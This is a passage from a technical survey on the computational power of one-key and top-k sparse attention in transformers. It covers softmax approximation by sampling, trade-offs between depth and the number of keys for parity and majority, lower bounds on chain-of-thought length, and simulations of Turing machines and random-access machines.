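Haris gives a mathematical guarantee for retrieving a few keys, based on a link between softmax and one-key attention. If we add the noise −ln(−ln U) to each key's score, with U drawn at random between 0 and 1 separately for each key, the key with the highest total is a random draw from the softmax weights. A key with 30% of the weight is selected 30% of the time. A one-key head with this noise therefore returns the softmax output on average, and averaging enough runs approximates that output as closely as desired.

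Adding noise to every key would save nothing, but most keys have no realistic chance of winning. Mussmann and colleagues showed in 2017 how to exploit this:

1. Find the k keys with the highest scores and add noise to each. Let M be the highest total.
2. Any other key scores at most as much as the lowest of these k. To win, it needs noise greater than the difference between M and that lowest score.
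3. Draw at random how many of the other keys have noise that large, and which ones they are. On average there are at most n/k.
4. Return the key with the highest total among all of these.

The result is an exact draw from the softmax weights. Choosing k = √n balances the two groups. For a million keys, each draw involves the top 1,000 and, on average, at most 1,000 others. Haris proves that averages built from such draws come within any chosen percentage of the softmax output, with high probability. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but with the inverse square of the allowed error.

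The guarantee assumes that an index can find the top √n keys quickly and that the entries of the value vectors grow no faster than log n. The proof also requires that those entries are not negative and that the outputs are not close to zero. If positive and negative values nearly cancel, keeping the percentage error small requires far more draws.

For practical use, Haris recommends a simpler method that takes the top k keys and ℓ others at random, then scales up the random keys' contribution to make up for the keys it left out. Its proven bound is much weaker. For an error of about 0.1 with 99% certainty on a million keys, the bound's conditions require about 170,000 top keys and as many random ones. The method may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

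The random sample lets these methods handle heads that average over many keys, such as the majority head from the previous section. All scores are equal in that head, so the top keys are arbitrary, but a random sample can still estimate the fraction of 1s. With 1,000 randomly sampled bits, the estimate is typically off by 1.6 percentage points, which is far too much to decide a close vote such as 50.1% against 49.9%. A method that approximates softmax therefore may not compute majority exactly, even though softmax can.

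### Tens to thousands of keys, not one

The number of keys that enter the softmax or the average for each query varies widely between designs:

| Design | Keys read by each head | Context length |
|---|---|---|
| Reformer | About 64 per round of hashing | 65,536 |
| MagicPIG | About 1,900 | 96,000 |
| Unlimiformer with BART | 1,024 | Up to 500,000 |
| RetrievalAttention | 740 or 2,640 | 128,000 |
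| Asymmetric indexing | About 7,500 | 171,000 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 2,048 | 131,072 |

All of these systems read more than one key per query. Brösamle and Eckstein could choose their weights so that one key always held everything a head needed, but most of the systems in the table have to approximate heads that learned to use softmax over every key. Even DeepSeek, which trained its model to work with a selection of keys, has each head average over 2,048 of them.

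## How depth and the number of retrieved keys trade against each other

The proofs that one key is too few all assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. If the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length, one key per head is enough to compute parity and majority in a single pass. Models that read more keys need fewer layers, but how far depth and keys can replace each other depends on the task.

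### Twice as many tokens with each layer

With a single head, the earlier limit of (H + 1)ᴸ tokens for H one-key heads and L layers becomes 2ᴸ, so 17 layers are enough for 2¹⁷ = 131,072 tokens. The limit doubles with each layer because a token keeps the information it has already combined and can read another token that has combined information from just as many tokens.

Vectors have limited room, so the model has to compress what it combines. For parity, one bit is enough. Each position reads the bit one place back, then the result two places back, then the result four places back, and each time keeps only the parity of its own bit and the one it reads. Positions with nothing that far back read a start marker, which counts as 0. For the string 1011010, this takes three layers:

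| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 1 (reads one back) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 2 (reads two back) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 3 (reads four back) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last position ends with 0, which is correct because the string has four 1s. Each other position ends with the parity of the string up to that point, and these are the bits a chain of thought would write out one at a time. For majority, the positions add counts of 1s instead, so each vector must hold a number as large as n, which takes about log₂ n bits.

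If a head reads k other tokens, each layer multiplies the total by k + 1. For 131,072 tokens this gives:

| Other tokens read per layer | Layers needed | Tokens read by one position in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 15 | 5 | 75 |
| 63 | 3 | 189 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 4,096 |

The one-key model reads the fewest tokens in total, but it must run 17 searches in sequence. A single count occupies all the layers that run these searches, whereas a hardmax head could do it in one layer.

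### Every regular language in logarithmic depth

Brösamle and Eckstein adapt the same doubling from earlier work to recognise any regular language without generating tokens. A finite automaton recognises such a language by reading the string once from left to right. For parity, its states are "even" and "odd".

A position in the middle of the string does not know which state the automaton will be in when it gets there. The transformer therefore stores the outcome for every possible state. For (ab)*, the automaton has three states, and short stretches of text have these outcomes:

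| Stretch | If the automaton expects a | If it expects b | If it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Expects b | Failed | Failed |
| b | Failed | Expects a | Failed |
| ab | Expects a | Failed | Failed |
| ba | Failed | Expects b | Failed |

The row for ab can be computed from the rows for a and b alone. For each state, the row for a gives the outcome of a, and the row for b gives the outcome of b from there. Any two neighbouring stretches combine in the same way, however long they are. After enough doublings, the last position holds the outcomes for the entire string, and the model reads off the one for the starting state.

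Each layer has one head. For the head to look 2ʲ positions back, the feed-forward network subtracts 2ʲ from the position's binary address, and the head uses the difference as its query. Brösamle and Eckstein state the result for hardmax attention, but one-key attention gives the same outputs because the best key for a binary address is always unique.

The model needs r + 2 layers for strings of up to 2ʳ − 1 symbols, or 19 layers for 131,071 symbols. One of the two extra layers turns symbols into outcomes, and the other outputs the answer. With a fixed number of layers, one-key attention can recognise only the regular languages in AC0, which exclude parity.

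The network has to grow only a little for longer strings but a lot for automata with many states. For an automaton with q states, the outcomes fill q·⌈log₂ q⌉ entries of the vector, and the feed-forward network needs about 2q²·⌈log₂ q⌉ neurons to combine them. Three states need 6 entries and about 36 neurons, while a thousand states need 10,000 entries and about 20 million neurons. A Turing machine has far too many possible tape contents to tabulate this way.

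### One layer has to read half the input

A one-layer model has no partial results to build on. Suppose it has H heads at an end marker, each of which reads k of the n bits. Each head ranks the possible pairs of position and bit value. We can go down the first head's ranking and fix each bit at the value listed, skipping any pair that contradicts an earlier choice, until the head has its k keys. We can then do the same for the other heads.

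This fixes at most H·k bits, and the rest can no longer affect what the heads read. If H·k is less than n/2, setting all the other bits to 1 gives a majority of 1s, and setting them all to 0 does not. The model gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

A single head with k = n/2 is enough for even n. It ranks 0s above 1s, and the 1s lack a majority exactly when every key it retrieves is a 0. For 131,072 bits, one layer therefore needs 65,536 keys. Adding a second layer brings most of the benefit of depth, because 362 keys per layer are then enough. With three layers, 50 keys per layer are enough.

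Approximating the output of softmax runs into a similar problem. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) points out that if all keys are identical, they receive equal weight, so no small subset can hold much of the total. With 131,072 identical keys, any 2,048 of them hold 1.6% of the weight. The paper therefore studies fast search only for queries where some key holds a constant fraction of the weight.

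*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a different limit for a single layer that selects blocks of tokens. The layer compresses each block into a short summary, scores the summaries and reads the best blocks in full. The task is 2-Sum, in which each token holds a number and the layer has to determine, for each token, whether its number and an earlier token's number add up to a multiple of M. Each summary has to identify all the numbers in its block, which takes at least on the order of b·log n bits for a block of b tokens in a text of n tokens. For blocks of 64 tokens in a text of 65,536, that is roughly 1,000 bits. Full attention can solve the task with one head and only three entries per key.

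Ye and colleagues present this as a limit on tasks that need uniform attention, but their proof covers only 2-Sum, which does not need an average. A one-key head that scores tokens separately can also solve 2-Sum. The head searches for the number that would complete the sum, and the feed-forward network checks whether the retrieved number does. If ties go to the leftmost key, a token retrieves itself only when no earlier token matches. The difficulty in their theorem comes from scoring a block by its summary, not from reading few tokens.

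### Computing an address before looking it up

Parity and majority only require the model to gather information. In many other tasks, the information it gathers determines what it has to look up next. Ding gives the example of debugging a large program, where a model first has to use calls scattered over many files to work out which function contains the bug, and then read that function.

Andreev's function, which comes from circuit theory, is a simple version of this. The input consists of a table of N = 2ᵐ bits and m blocks of about N/m bits each. The parity of each block gives one bit of an address, and the answer is the table entry at that address. Take N = 8, with entries numbered from 0:

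- The table is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.
- The blocks are 01, 11 and 10, with parities 1, 0 and 1.
- The address is 101, or 5 in decimal, and entry 5 is 0.

If one bit in the first block changes, the address becomes 001 and the answer changes to 1.

Full attention computes this in two layers. In the first, one head averages over all tokens, with a separate coordinate for each block. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives the number of 1s in each block, and the feed-forward network computes whether each count is odd. In the second layer, a head looks up the table entry by its binary address. That lookup has a unique best key, so only the averaging layer needs to attend to more than one key.

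The two-layer version's feed-forward network needs about as many neurons as the table has entries. Ding also gives a three-layer version that needs only about log N neurons. It looks up whether each count is odd, much as the two-layer hardmax model for parity does, and uses log₂ N heads to do so.

### Ding's lower bound for top-k attention

In each layer of Ding's sparse model, a token scores every token it is allowed to read, selects the k with the highest scores, and computes its new state from its own state and theirs. The scoring and updating functions can be anything, except that a score may depend only on the positions and states of the two tokens involved. Without this condition, selection alone could compute any yes-or-no function of the entire input, for example by selecting the first token for yes and the second for no.

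DeepSeek Sparse Attention fits this model with one selection per layer. Let L be the number of layers, H the number of separate selections per layer and B the number of bits in a token's state. Ding proves that a model that is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε of random inputs must satisfy

(C·H·(k + log₂(NH)))ᴸ⁻¹ · (B + log₂ N) ≥ c·ε²·N / (log N · log log N)

where C and c are constants. The exponent is L − 1 because the last layer has to do the lookup, which leaves only L − 1 layers for computing the address. With three layers, one selection per layer and small states, k has to be roughly √N. The cube root of N would be enough to gather the whole input and compute its parity. If k is N to the power of 0.4, the model can therefore compute parity exactly, but on Andreev's function it does barely better than guessing once N is large.

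Hahn's theorem guarantees only that a one-key model gets some inputs wrong. Ding's theorem covers the average input and applies to any number of retrieved keys, k, that grows slowly enough.

The proof measures how much information the model must hold about the table:

1. Fix nearly all the address bits at random and leave one free bit in each block. The m free bits can still produce every address, so the model has to be able to return any of the N table entries. If the table is random, any complete description of the model's remaining behaviour takes at least about 2.9·ε²·N bits.
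2. Capture the selections in the first layer as in Hahn's proof, but with k keys instead of one. Once k fixed bits near the top of a token's ranking have their better values, nothing lower can enter, so the selection depends on only about k + log N of the free bits.
3. Repeat this for every layer except the last, fixing more bits each time. In the end, almost every token has a constant state.
4. For the last layer, describe the few states that still vary. For each possible state of the final token, add the k constant keys that it scores highest. No other constant key can ever be selected, so the description is complete.

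If k and B are too small, this description is shorter than the first step allows, which is a contradiction.

The third step is harder than the second, because in later layers each key's state depends on several free bits. Ding represents each state as a decision tree, a procedure that reads one bit at a time and uses the values read so far to choose the next bit. A key has a particular score only if certain bits have certain values. If we list these conditions from highest score to lowest, the selected keys belong to the first k conditions that hold.

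Suppose that each condition involves at most W bits and that each bit stays free with probability p. Ding's top-k switching lemma gives an upper bound on the probability that the tree for finding the first k conditions needs r or more questions:

2ᵏ · (16pW / (1 − p))ʳ

For k = 1, this is the task in Håstad's switching lemma of 1986, a standard tool for proving that AC0 circuits cannot compute functions such as parity. The lemma thus further links one-key attention to AC0. For larger k, about k extra questions offset the factor 2ᵏ. Ding chooses p so that the expression in brackets is below 1/4. With one selection per layer and 131,072 tokens, trees of depth 171 are then almost always enough for k = 1, and trees of depth 2,218 for k = 2,048.

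### From one key to 2,048

For k = 1, one selection per layer and states of at most some fixed power of log N bits, the left side of Ding's inequality is roughly a power of log N, with an exponent that grows with L. Taking logarithms gives

L ≥ about log N / log log N

so no fixed number of layers is enough for every length. The doubling method needs log₂ N + 1 layers, where the first log₂ N compute the address and the last looks up the entry. For N = 65,536 this is 17 layers. The two limits differ by a factor of about log log N, which is 4 for this N if the logarithms are to base 2. Separate selections enter the inequality in much the same way as keys, so a layer with many one-key heads can also get by with less depth.

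Now let the model read 2,048 keys, as DeepSeek's does, and keep N = 65,536. The whole input then has 131,072 bits. Three sparse layers can solve the task with states of only 16 bits:

1. In the first layer, 32 tokens each read 2,048 address bits and compute the 16 parities for their part.
2. In the second layer, the last token reads these 32 tokens and combines their results into the address.
3. In the third layer, it looks up the table entry.

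With larger states, two layers are enough. In the first, 512 tokens each collect 128 bits of the table, while 32 others compute the partial parities. In the second, the last token reads all 544 of these tokens, which gives it the address and the table. Each state needs 128 bits, or eight 16-bit numbers, and real models have thousands of numbers per token. For an input of about a million bits, the same method needs states of 1,024 bits. Sparse attention therefore matches the two layers of full attention at these lengths. However, the final update has to pick one entry out of the whole table, which may take a very large feed-forward network.

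The lower bound does not contradict this, because it applies to much longer inputs. With the constants in Ding's proof, it rules out an exact two-layer model with k = 2,048 only when the table has more than 200 billion bits, even with states as small as about 40 bits.

For a model with dozens of layers that reads thousands of keys, the inequality holds easily at any practical length. Ding suggests that sparse attention may help explain why open-weight models have fallen behind closed ones, but the theorem does not establish a limit for models this deep. Extending it would be difficult because, according to Ding, a similar bound for four layers with k = N^0.6 would settle a long-standing open problem about circuits of majority gates.

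A deep model could still run out of layers if a task required many rounds of gathering and lookup, each depending on the one before. With the constructions above, 30 layers would allow 15 rounds at two layers per round, or 10 at three. Nobody has shown that sparse attention needs the extra layer in every round. Ding also leaves open how many full-attention layers a mixed model needs, and how much depth a model loses when several layers share the same selection of keys.

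### Letting width or depth grow

*Fast attention mechanisms* shows what attention based on approximate search can compute if the vectors widen as the input grows. The paper compares transformers with massively parallel computation, a model of large computer clusters. For an input of N words, each machine has memory for N^ε words, where ε is between 0 and 1. In each round, each machine can run any computation on its own data, and then the machines exchange messages. No machine may send or receive more than its memory holds. With N = 65,536 and ε = 1/2, each machine holds 256 words. To add up the whole input, 256 machines each add 256 numbers and send their sums to one machine, which adds those, so one exchange is enough.

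The paper's attention head gives some weight to every key within distance r of the query and none to keys farther than c·r, where c is greater than 1. Such a transformer can compute anything a cluster can compute in R rounds, using a number of layers proportional to R. Its width (the number of heads times the number of entries per head) has to be about N^(ε + δ), where δ can be any small positive number. For the cluster above and δ = 0.1, this is about 776 before constant factors. A cluster can also simulate the transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its layers. If c is large, this simulation needs close to N machines, while the known simulation of full attention may need N².

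The hashing algorithm in the paper stores the sum of the values and the number of keys in each bucket, so a query gets a bucket's average without reading its keys individually. If all keys are identical, they fall into the same bucket, and a head returns the exact average of all values. It can therefore compute majority in a single layer with one lookup per hash table. The limit of n/2 keys does not apply, because one stored sum can include the values of any number of keys.

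De Schouwer, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Dong (2026), in *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers*, let depth grow instead. They use top-k attention in transformers whose tokens are the nodes of a graph. They prove that top-k transformers can approximate any full-attention transformer to within any chosen average error over any limited range of inputs. Two heads of dimension 1 and feed-forward networks with four neurons are always enough, but there is no limit on the number of layers.

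Their proof follows an earlier one by Yun and colleagues for softmax. The earlier proof requires only that softmax approaches hardmax as the scores are scaled up, and top-k attention has the same property. In that construction, each head uses the same number as a token's key and value. Tied keys therefore have the same value, so the argument should also work for k = 1.

The construction divides the input space into small cells, so the number of layers can become enormous. Ten tokens with two numbers each, and ten steps per number, give 10²⁰ cells. De Schouwer and colleagues state that the theorem does not make top-k attention as powerful as full attention at the same depth. They also found that a single top-k layer is a very poor approximation of a full layer with the same weights until k is close to the number of tokens. In their benchmarks, full attention scored 44.4 and top-k attention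 39.7 on labelling image regions, while their results on two peptide datasets were close.

*A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a wide range of sparse patterns, including those that depend on the input. The main condition is that every token can reach every other through some sequence of layers. Ding's theorem shows that this condition is not enough when the number of layers is fixed.

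### What each result allows to grow

The results are compatible because they keep different quantities fixed:

| Result | Fixed | Growing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn | One key per head, number of heads, number of layers | Input length; vectors may have any size | Parity and majority are impossible |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | One key, one head per layer | Layers and vector length, with log n | Every regular language |
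| Ding, lower bound | Layers, selections per layer | Keys, more slowly than N^(1/(L−1)); states, with a power of log N | Close to guessing on Andreev's function |
| Ding, small-state construction | Layers, one selection per layer | Keys, at least N^(1/(L−1)); states, with log N | Andreev's function exactly |
| *Fast attention mechanisms* | Layers, for a fixed number of rounds | Heads times entries per head, with a power of N | Whatever a cluster computes in those rounds |
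| De Schouwer and colleagues | Input length, keys, heads, head size | Layers, without limit | Approximates any full-attention transformer |

None of these results settles whether one-key attention with logarithmic depth can replace every hardmax head. Doubling can compute an average over all tokens or over all earlier occurrences of the same word. In the second case, each token first finds the latest earlier occurrence and stores its address. In the next layer, it reads the address stored there, which points two occurrences back. The distance doubles with each further layer, and the token adds up values as it goes.

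This works because all occurrences of a word belong to the same chain. In general, each query of a hardmax head can have its own set of tied keys, and these sets may partly overlap. A token in the middle would then have to store a separate partial sum for each query that might read it, and a vector whose length grows only with log n cannot hold that many.

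## How many tokens a one-key model must generate

One-key models can compute parity in a single pass if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. A trained model has a fixed number of layers, but a one-key model can still run any algorithm if it generates a long enough chain of thought. For parity and several other simple problems, the chain has to grow at least in proportion to the input length.

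### One token per machine step

Amiri and colleagues show that one-key models can simulate any Turing machine by generating one token per step. Each token names the cell under the tape head, the machine's action (a move or a write) and its new state. To find the symbol in the current cell, one head searches for the latest token that wrote to it. If the whole sequence has at most N tokens, the score of a token is the sum of:

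- 3N if the token names the right cell
- 2N if its action was a write
- its position in the sequence

With N = 100, writes to the right cell at positions 40 and 70 score 540 and 570. A visit to that cell at position 80 that writes nothing scores 380, and a write to another cell at position 90 scores 290. The head therefore retrieves position 70. A second head reads the original input symbol, in case no step has written to the cell.

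This takes a fixed number of layers and heads, whereas Brösamle and Eckstein's binary search needs more layers for longer runs. But every cell needs an entry in the vectors and tokens in the vocabulary, so both grow with the length of the run.

A Turing machine's running time gives only an upper limit on the length of the chain of thought. The machine needs about n steps to compute the AND of n bits, because it may have to read them all, but a single one-key head can compute it without a chain of thought.

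### Why a short chain can be fixed in advance

Amiri and colleagues prove that if a one-key model's chain of thought always grows more slowly than its input, then one can fix a small share of the input bits so that the answer is the same whatever the other bits are. This share can be as small as desired for long enough inputs.

Hahn's restriction argument does not show this directly, because it covers a fixed number of layers. Each generated token adds another pass through the layers, so a growing chain makes the computation deeper and deeper. Amiri and colleagues use the restriction only on the input, where it leaves every vector in every layer dependent on at most c free bits. They then fix the chain one token at a time:

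1. The model computes the first generated token at the last input position. Fix the free bits that this position's vectors depend on. The token is now the same for all remaining inputs.
2. At the position of that token, take the first head and work out the highest score that each earlier position could still reach. Pick the position with the highest of these scores.
3. If that position holds a generated token, its vectors are already constant. If it holds an input bit, fix the at most c free bits that its vector depends on, so that it reaches its highest score. No other position can now beat it, so the head always reads the same thing.
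4. Do the same for every other head and layer. The next generated token is then constant too, and the process continues to the end of the chain.

With H heads in each of L layers, this fixes at most c·H·L input bits per generated token. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, the fraction of input bits fixed approaches zero.

Parity stays undecided as long as one bit is free, so its chain must grow at least in proportion to n. The theorem also covers majority, which stays undecided until about half the bits are fixed. Suppose c = 50 and the model has six layers of eight heads. Each generated token then requires fixing at most 2,400 input bits. If 900,000 bits of a million-bit input are still free after the initial restriction, a chain for parity needs at least 375 tokens. The real value of c is far larger than 50, as it was in Hahn's proof, so the theorem describes how the chain grows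 but gives no useful minimum at practical input lengths.

The known constructions also allow very short chains. With the doubling method from the previous section, six layers of one head each can take in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 new bits for every generated token. For L layers of H heads each, the number is (H + 1)ᴸ − 1, which is 531,440 for six layers of eight heads. A one-key model of that size could compute the parity of half a million bits without a chain. Beyond that length, the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input, because the layers and heads stay fixed. The lower bound does not apply to a model whose depth grows with the input.

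### No chain or a linear one

One-key models recognise the regular languages in AC0 without a chain of thought. Amiri and colleagues prove that all other regular languages need a chain at least linear in the input length, so no regular language has a minimum chain length in between, such as √n tokens.

The proof uses a counter that exists inside every regular language outside AC0. Each such language has two blocks of symbols of equal length, one that advances the counter by one and one that leaves it unchanged. The counter returns to zero after a fixed number of advances. For parity, the blocks are 1 and 0, and the counter returns to zero after two advances. On a string made of these blocks, the model has to count how often the first block occurs, and fixing most of the blocks still does not determine the count.

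Amiri and colleagues also study three problems that are not regular languages:

| Problem | Chain must be at least of order | Chain known to work |
|---|---|---|
| Middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers | n | n log n, by a fast Fourier method that gives the whole product |
| Median of n numbers | n | n, by listing the smaller half in order |
| Whether a path connects two points in a directed graph | Edges × log(points) | The same order, by breadth-first search |

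Multiplication contains a parity problem. Suppose we number the bits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and pair each bit of one factor with each bit of the other. Ignoring carries, bit n of the product is 1 if an odd number of the pairs whose positions add up to n contain two 1s. The middle bits of the product depend on the most pairs, and small transformers trained to multiply 12-bit numbers without a chain made most of their errors on those bits. With the Fourier chain, they got over 99.8% of products right at every length from 8 to 16 bits.

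For one-bit numbers, the median is essentially the majority. The chain that lists the smaller half uses one head per binary digit, so it meets the condition of a fixed number of heads only if the numbers have a fixed number of digits.

The bound for graphs comes from encoding parity as a graph. Each bit of a string has two points, "even" and "odd". A 0 adds edges from even to even and from odd to odd at the next bit, and a 1 adds edges from even to odd and from odd to even. A path leads from the first even point to the last even point exactly when the string has an even number of 1s. This encoding supports a bound proportional to the number of edges, but it does not by itself justify the extra factor of log(points), because one bit of each edge's binary label is enough to show whether it crosses between even and odd.

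All these bounds are linear or nearly linear, and Amiri and colleagues explain why larger ones are hard to prove. A one-key model can simulate a Turing machine with one token per step, so a problem that needs quadratically many tokens would also need quadratic time on a Turing machine. Proving such lower bounds for specific problems has been extremely difficult, even for problems that probably take exponential time.

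Some problems need longer chains, at least for hardmax attention. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that slightly longer chains always make more problems solvable. For example, some problem can be solved with about n^1.01 tokens but not with about n. The proof relies on a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time, and it does not show that any familiar problem, such as finding a path, needs a longer chain.

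### Filler tokens

Some researchers have tried chains of one repeated token, such as a dot, to give a model extra computation without intermediate results. Amiri and colleagues prove that a model with one-key attention can compute parity this way only if the number of dots grows faster than any power of n. The dots carry no information about the input, so the model in effect makes a single pass over a longer string. A single pass keeps the model inside AC0, where a function can be sensitive to many bits only if the string is very long.

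Exponentially many dots are enough to compute the parity of n bits. The construction assigns one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs to each dot. At each dot, a head searches for a bit where the actual input differs from the assigned one. A later token looks up the only dot with no difference and outputs the parity of its assigned string. For 20 bits, this takes about a million dots, while a normal chain of thought takes 20 tokens.

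*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a related result for small trained transformers. The models had to compute the combined effect of a long sequence of operations. Parity is the simplest of these tasks. The models solved them at every length with a chain of thought, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain's contents.

### Skipping steps in practice

Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity to see how far a trained model can shorten its chain. The models had two layers of two heads each, and the strings had up to 500 bits. The full chain gave the parity of every prefix, and shorter chains gave only every k-th parity. The models succeeded when k was at most about 3. By the formula above, a one-key model of this size could take in (2 + 1)² − 1 = 8 bits per token, so training fell short of what the architecture can express. Adding dots did not help the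 models handle longer strings.

The researchers also gave parity problems of 10 to 70 bits to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini. In correct answers, the length of the reasoning grew at least linearly with the number of bits. DeepSeek-R1 copied out the bits, counted the 1s and then checked whether the count was even. The results for multiplication and medians were similar.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel et al., 2026) found that the number of reasoning tokens a newer model, GPT-5.2, generated grew roughly linearly with input length on majority, graph paths and finding three numbers that add up to a multiple of another. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect with reasoning, but without it fell to chance as inputs grew to 101 items. When the model had to reason in its visible output, limits of 50 or 100 words lowered its accuracy on the last two tasks,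 but 200 words were enough even for the longest inputs, so GPT-5.2 often used more tokens than it needed.

These experiments do not test the one-key theorem directly, because the models use softmax. Tomlinson and colleagues explain the linear growth differently. In their theory, however the text is split in two, only a fixed-size summary and a fixed number of individual tokens can pass from the first part to the second when the model generates a token. Majority then needs a linear chain, because the number of 1s in the first part does not fit into the summary. Parity needs no chain, because a one-bit summary is enough. The two theories agree on majority but disagree on parity, because in the theory of one-key attention it also matters whether a fixed number of layers can compute that bit.

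Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another kind of attention allows shorter chains for these problems that models can also learn.

### Fixed-size models with a queue

The simulations so far use larger models for longer runs. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that such a family of growing models does not establish Turing completeness in the usual sense, which requires one fixed system to handle inputs of every length.

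*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps both the number of weights and their precision fixed. The transformer simulates a machine that stores its memory in a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front and adds one at the back. If the queue always holds s symbols, the front symbol is the one the machine added s steps earlier. The transformer therefore computes each new token from the latest token, which contains the machine's state, and the token s places before the new one.

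The head that reads this token has a unique best key, so one-key and hardmax attention give the same result. The distance is also known in advance, so the model could fetch the token without searching. Only the function that encodes distances has to change with the window size of s tokens, so someone must know the memory limit before the run starts. When s is at least the input length, such models can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves with about s cells.

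The chain is longer because the machine may have to cycle through the entire queue once to move the tape head one cell to the left. Each step of the original Turing machine can therefore take about s tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction avoids this slowdown, but its models grow with the logarithm of the time limit.

Li and Wang, in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), reduce the number of tokens by using queues of different sizes. They replace each tape with two stacks, lists that the machine changes only at the top. One holds the cells to the left of the tape head and the other holds those to its right. They spread each stack over several levels of queues, with the top items in the shortest ones. The machine rarely needs the long queues, so most steps rotate only a short one.

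For a Turing machine with k tapes and a transformer with K heads in all its layers together, each machine step takes about s^(6k/K) tokens. With two tapes and a million cells, this gives:

| Heads in all layers | Levels of queues | Tokens per machine step, before constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 24 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 36 | 3 | 100 |
| 72 | 6 | 10 |

The constant factors grow with the number of levels, so adding heads eventually stops helping. Each head still reads a single token at a fixed distance. Li and Wang suggest that real models could use a similar pattern, attending to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places back. They have not tested whether training would produce such a simulation.

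### Reading a memory cell by its address

A Turing machine runs most algorithms slowly because its tape head has to travel to each cell it needs. Ordinary computers can go straight to any address. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) simulate a computer like this using one-key attention that picks the rightmost key when several tie.

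Each time their model changes memory, it writes a record into its chain with an address and a value, both in binary. Suppose one record sets cell 5 to 7 and a later one sets it to 9. To read cell 5, a head searches for records with that address. Both match equally well, and the rightmost rule selects the later one. A second lookup then fetches the value from a known distance away.

The tie rule is essential here because a leftmost head would return the outdated 7, and a hardmax head would blend the two records. Brösamle and Eckstein's binary search works with any tie rule but needs more layers for longer runs, while Li and colleagues need a fixed number of layers.

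If the machine uses w-bit numbers, an instruction such as addition or comparison takes about w tokens, and multiplication takes about w². The word size w grows logarithmically with the input length plus the running time. No method with a fixed vocabulary can do much better in general, because writing a w-bit number takes about w tokens.

Sorting a million items takes about 20 million instructions. With 25-bit numbers, the chain of thought has about 500 million tokens before constant factors. A Turing machine that carried out the same instructions one by one could need about 20 trillion steps, and a chain of thought that followed it would have about as many tokens.

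The model has a fixed number of layers, but its number of heads grows with w and its vector length grows with w². Li and colleagues also give versions with fixed-length vectors. These versions use hardmax attention and either pass vectors from one step to the next instead of ordinary tokens or add a recurrent layer, which updates a stored state at every token.

### Repeating layers instead of generating tokens

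A looped transformer applies the same block of layers R times before it generates a token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* uses this to carry out R steps of Li and Wang's queue machine per token, which makes both the chain and the window of visible tokens about R times shorter.

Each repetition can read only what earlier positions stored during the same repetition, so the construction chooses queue lengths that put every needed symbol there. With a queue of length 7 and three repetitions, for example, each position covers three machine steps, and each step needs the symbol that the machine added six steps earlier. That symbol is always two positions back, in the same repetition. The model generates tokens for steps 6, 9, 12 and so on, and the steps in between appear only in its internal vectors.

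The total computation and stored data stay the same, and the model still carries out the machine's steps one after another even when the chain is short. The construction also assumes that the input is already arranged correctly in the KV cache, and it does not count the work of putting it there. Because R can grow with the input, the number of layers the model runs per token is no longer fixed, so the lower bounds of Amiri and colleagues do not apply.

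### Parity by each method

The alternatives for parity differ in what must grow with the length of the input. Softmax can compute parity in four layers, but *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that the known constructions need position vectors whose entries grow fast enough with length. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a single softmax layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. The table compares the methods for a string of 131,071 bits, and its token counts include the answer. The row for logarithmic depth uses the construction by Brösamle and Eckstein.

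| Method | Layers | Heads per layer | Tokens generated | What grows with the input length n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, single pass | 2 | 1 | 1 | Numerical precision, with log n |
| Softmax, single pass | 4 | A fixed number | 1 | Entries of the position vectors |
| Softmax, single pass, one layer | 1 | 131,071 | 1 | Heads, in proportion to n |
| One key, logarithmic depth | 19 | 1 | 1 | Layers and vector length, with log n |
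| One key, fixed depth, every prefix | 1 | 1 | 131,071 | Tokens, in proportion to n; vector length, with log n |
| One key, fixed depth, 63 bits per token | 6 | 1 | 2,081 | Tokens, in proportion to n; vector length, with log n |

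## Whether the best key can be found without scanning them all

Counts of layers and generated tokens leave out the work each lookup takes. A one-key head uses only one value, but if it must compare its query with every key to choose that value, it is hardly faster than full attention. Whether a faster search exists depends largely on how many entries each key has. With two entries, a search takes time logarithmic in the number of keys, n. When the number of entries grows with log n, a standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that no method can guarantee a substantial speedup on every input.

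### What the simulation costs

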